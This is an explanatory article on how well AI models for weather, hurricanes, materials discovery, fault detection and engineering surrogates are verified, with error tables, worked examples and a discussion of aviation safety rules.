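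The AIFS needs a description of the current atmosphere to start from, and the AIFS ensemble takes this from the IFS, so ECMWF could not switch the IFS off. ECMWF produces the description by combining an earlier short-term forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, planes, ships and ground stations.

A change to the IFS can cause a distribution shift for the AIFS. In its plans for users, ECMWF (2026) considers it highly probable that every IFS upgrade will also require an AIFS upgrade. ECMWF compared the forecasts the new AIFS ensemble made from the old IFS's starting states with those it made from the new IFS's. A hospital could similarly check a new slide scanner by scanning the same slides on both machines before it retires the old one.

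NOAA, the US weather agency, put three AI-based systems into operation in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe how they work:

- The AIGFS is Google's GraphCast with further training on data from NOAA and ECMWF. A 16-day forecast takes about 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of NOAA's physics-based model. NOAA's energy comparisons leave out training, as TechSpot reports.
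- The AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 such forecasts.
- The HGEFS pools those 31 with the 31 forecasts of NOAA's physics-based ensemble.

The pooled ensemble was more accurate than either half for all major weather variables, including temperature and wind. Its hurricane track forecasts also improved, but its intensity forecasts were worse than those of the physics-based ensemble alone.

Simple averaging could produce both results. Suppose two forecasts of temperature each have an average squared error of 4 and no bias. Averaging them reduces the squared error to 2 if their errors are uncorrelated, or to 3 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. But averaging does not remove a bias. If one forecast underestimates a hurricane's winds by 5 knots and the other by 25, their average is 15 knots too low.

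### Hurricane tracks

NOAA's National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strongest wind every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with its best reconstruction of what each storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, the first year the centre used AI weather models in its daily work.

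They measure skill against a baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The table shows average track errors in nautical miles. Within each column, every method is scored on the same set of forecasts.

| Method | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
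|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 49 | 169 | 41 | 112 |
| Google DeepMind | 41 | 173 | 39 | 87 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 65 | 175 | 54 | 136 |
| NOAA, physics-based (GFS) | 79 | 362 | 55 | 159 |
| Baseline | 191 | 429 | 149 | 404 |

In 2025, DeepMind's model had the smallest track error of any single model at every forecast length in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. It also beat the official track forecast at seven of the eight forecast lengths in the Atlantic and six of the eight in the eastern Pacific. Two days ahead in the Atlantic, for example, its skill was 78 per cent and the official forecast's was 74 per cent. These results mostly contradict Hogsett's statement, in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, that the official forecast surpasses any individual model.

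Forecasters could consult DeepMind's predictions while preparing their own, so the model may have contributed to the official forecast's accuracy. The five-day figures are also uncertain because they come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them made a few hours apart for the same storm.

The centre published its 2025 results in March 2026, so official figures for the 2026 season are probably some months away. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives unofficial figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. In these figures, DeepMind's model again had the smallest track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day errors were up to 30 per cent smaller than those of the official forecast.

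Much of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic's only hurricane of the season, Isaias, struck in October, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), too late for Franklin's figures. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

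A model with a low average error can still change its predictions sharply from one forecast to the next. DeepMind's model had the most accurate overall track for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, but its early forecasts jumped back and forth, while the official forecast moved steadily east. The centre that issues the official forecast accepts some loss of accuracy for this steadiness, because officials have to decide on evacuations and cannot reverse them every six hours.

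### Hurricane intensity

Results for intensity, measured as the strongest sustained wind, were more mixed. The table gives average errors in knots for 2025.

| Method | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 13.1 | 20.4 | 10.3 | 14.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 12.3 | 21.9 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Regional hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 15.5 | 21.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
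| ECMWF, physics-based | 24.3 | 35.3 | 18.6 | 26.0 |
| Baseline | 22.9 | 37.3 | 16.8 | 24.3 |

DeepMind's model was the best single model for forecasts two days ahead in both oceans, but a physics-based model designed for hurricanes was clearly better five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. In Franklin's figures for 2026, DeepMind's model roughly matched the official intensity forecast, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best.

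Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the AIFS had lower track errors than the official forecast in 2025, but essentially no skill at forecasting intensity. A user who chose a model by its track score alone could therefore have picked the AIFS without knowing that its wind forecasts were useless.

ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no skill at forecasting intensity, so this weakness is not limited to AI models. Coarse grids are probably part of the cause. If a hurricane has winds of 120 knots in a band 10 kilometres wide and 60 knots on either side, the average across a grid cell 30 kilometres wide, roughly the spacing of the AIFS grid, is 80 knots.

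The Hurricane Center scored a model that Google had developed with the centre specifically for hurricanes. This may explain why DeepMind's result differs from the finding by Chalumeau and colleagues that the peak winds of Google's FGN were too weak in 2025.

In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a simple correction to AIFS output. In tests on storms from 2025, it cut the intensity error to a third, according to Local 10. The uncorrected forecasts must therefore contain useful information about intensity, even though their wind speeds are far too low. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that professional forecasters prefer.

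Human forecasters still contribute to predicting when storms will strengthen suddenly. Cangialosi and colleagues define rapid intensification as a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, and count 23 episodes in the Atlantic in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than the models they were compared with. DeepMind's model was available for only part of one season, so these results provide little evidence of how it would compare with official forecasts.

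### A laboratory that checked its own results

Deep models can also run experiments. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders in four steps:

1. Researchers use calculations of stability to choose compounds that should exist.
2. Software proposes a recipe, partly from recipes in the scientific literature.
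3. Robots carry out the recipe.
4. Software works out from an X-ray measurement what the robots made, then uses the result to plan further attempts.

The original abstract, of which QxMD keeps a copy, reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the products and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. They also argued that the predictions did not account for disorder, in which two elements are randomly distributed over the same positions in a crystal. A compound predicted to be new, with each element in its own position, could therefore be a known disordered one.

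X-rays can struggle to distinguish the two. Layers of atoms a distance d apart produce a peak at the angle θ for which

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength. With a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms and layers 2 ångströms apart, θ is about 22.6 degrees. If two metals alternate from layer to layer, the pattern repeats only every 4 ångströms, which adds a peak at about 11.1 degrees. If the metals are mixed at random, this extra peak is missing. It is also very faint when the two metals scatter X-rays about equally, so software can easily report the ordered compound without good evidence for it.

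In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, a form of data leakage. Of the remaining 40, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. With the removed compound also taken off the list of targets, the 36 confirmed compounds give a success rate of 63 per cent, down from 71. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

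The correction removes the claim that Leeman and colleagues criticized most strongly, but still presents most of the identifications as correct. The new analysis is more credible because outside reviewers assessed it, although the original team carried it out using the same kind of measurement. A second method that is more sensitive to the arrangement of the atoms would provide better evidence about the disputed compounds.

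A-Lab's main weakness was that software both ran the experiments and judged whether they had succeeded. An error in the analysis could therefore count as a discovery and influence the next recipe.

### The same catalyst in four laboratories

Even correctly identified materials can give misleading training data if laboratories measure them differently. Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026) describes a test in which four US laboratories followed an agreed protocol and used the same rhodium catalyst, which helps turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. Their measurements of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product, still differed.

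One of the largest causes was how hard the researchers had shaken or stirred the mixture. The results became more consistent after further standardisation.

Such differences can mislead a model trained on pooled data. Suppose catalyst A really yields 60 per cent and catalyst B 65 per cent, but the laboratory that tests B always measures 10 points too low. The pooled data then show 60 for A and 55 for B, so a model learns to recommend the worse catalyst. Further measurements from the same two laboratories would only make the wrong answer look more certain. If both laboratories also tested the same catalyst, researchers could see the 10-point difference and correct for it.

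Scaling up a dataset by combining many sources adds useful variety only if the measurements are comparable or the model can account for their differences. Catalysts lose their activity over months or years, while most laboratory studies last only days. A model that predicts a catalyst's lifetime from such studies therefore has to extrapolate, even if its data are consistent.

### Fault detectors that recognise the machine

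A similar problem in engineering is that models that detect faults from vibrations are often tested on data from the same machines they were trained on. Researchers record a few machines for a long time, cut each recording into thousands of short segments, and split the segments at random into training and test data.

Suppose each of four pumps has a steady hum that depends on how it is bolted down, not on its condition.

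| Pump | Hum | Condition | Prediction when this pump is held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 Hz | Healthy | Faulty |
| B | 107 Hz | Healthy | Faulty |
| C | 104 Hz | Faulty | Healthy |
| D | 110 Hz | Faulty | Healthy |

A simple model gives each test segment the label of the training segment with the closest hum. With a random split, that segment always comes from the same pump, so the model makes no errors. If all the segments from one pump are held out, the closest hum belongs to a pump in the opposite condition, and every prediction is wrong.

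Real networks are not usually as bad as this, but a random split cannot show whether they have learned to recognise the fault or the individual machine. Splits that look more demanding can have the same flaw. A widely used set of recordings from Case Western Reserve University, in the US, includes the same damaged bearings at several motor loads, so a network trained on some loads and tested on another has already encountered the test bearings. A factory that wants to monitor new machines needs to test the network on machines that were left out of training entirely, and preferably on a whole site that was left out.

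### Little public evidence on industrial surrogates

There is much less public evidence on surrogate models for fluid flow or structural strength. Companies advertise faster simulations but seldom publish how often a surrogate misjudged a design that they later built and tested. Benchmarks such as PhysicsBench measure accuracy on prepared datasets, not in actual design work. There is no public record comparable to the Hurricane Center's yearly report or the FDA's list of recalls, so the absence of reported failures is weak evidence that surrogates are reliable.

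Some failures would be hard to notice even inside a company. Suppose an engineer uses a surrogate to rank 10,000 car shapes and runs a conventional solver on the best 20. If the surrogate overrates one of those 20, the engineer discovers the mistake from the solver's results, wasting only one simulation. But if it ranks an excellent shape too low to be simulated, the engineer does not discover the error.

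The engineer can look for such errors by running the solver on a random sample of the rejected shapes. If one per cent of the rejected shapes are excellent, a sample of 100 has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. This check takes five times as many simulations as testing the best 20, so a busy design team might skip it.

### Safety rules and safeguards

Aviation regulators require evidence before a component enters service. Developers can trace each part of conventional aircraft software to a written requirement, but they cannot do this for each weight in a network. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions. They must also test the network on independent data, show that it performs stably, and monitor whether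 it stays within its approved conditions. The guidance covers networks that assist people or work with them, and whose weights stay fixed after approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal rules for trustworthy AI.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets aviation's strictest safety targets. In large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. After n hours of testing without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing that a system meets the target would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous operation.

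A fallback can make a strict safety target more achievable. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and a separate monitor catches all but one in 10,000 of those errors and hands control to a simpler system. If the simpler system always works, a dangerous error gets through once in a billion hours. But if the network and the monitor rely on the same faulty sensor, the monitor might miss one error in ten, letting dangerous errors through a thousand times as often.

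ECMWF and NOAA run AI models alongside physics-based ones, which has a similar limit. If the two disagree, forecasters know to look more closely, but not which model is right. The models may also agree and both be wrong when they start from the same inaccurate estimate of the atmosphere's current state.

Physical checks don't need a second model, but they catch only impossible answers. A program can reject negative rainfall or a molecule with overlapping atoms, but not a forecast of 70-knot winds for a hurricane that will reach 140 knots, because a 70-knot hurricane is possible.

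Monitoring results after deployment can reveal this kind of error, and works best when the actual outcome is soon known. A weather service can detect a bias within a season, but a bridge owner may wait decades to learn that a surrogate underestimated metal fatigue. Bridge engineers therefore have to rely more on solver checks, physical tests and regular inspections.
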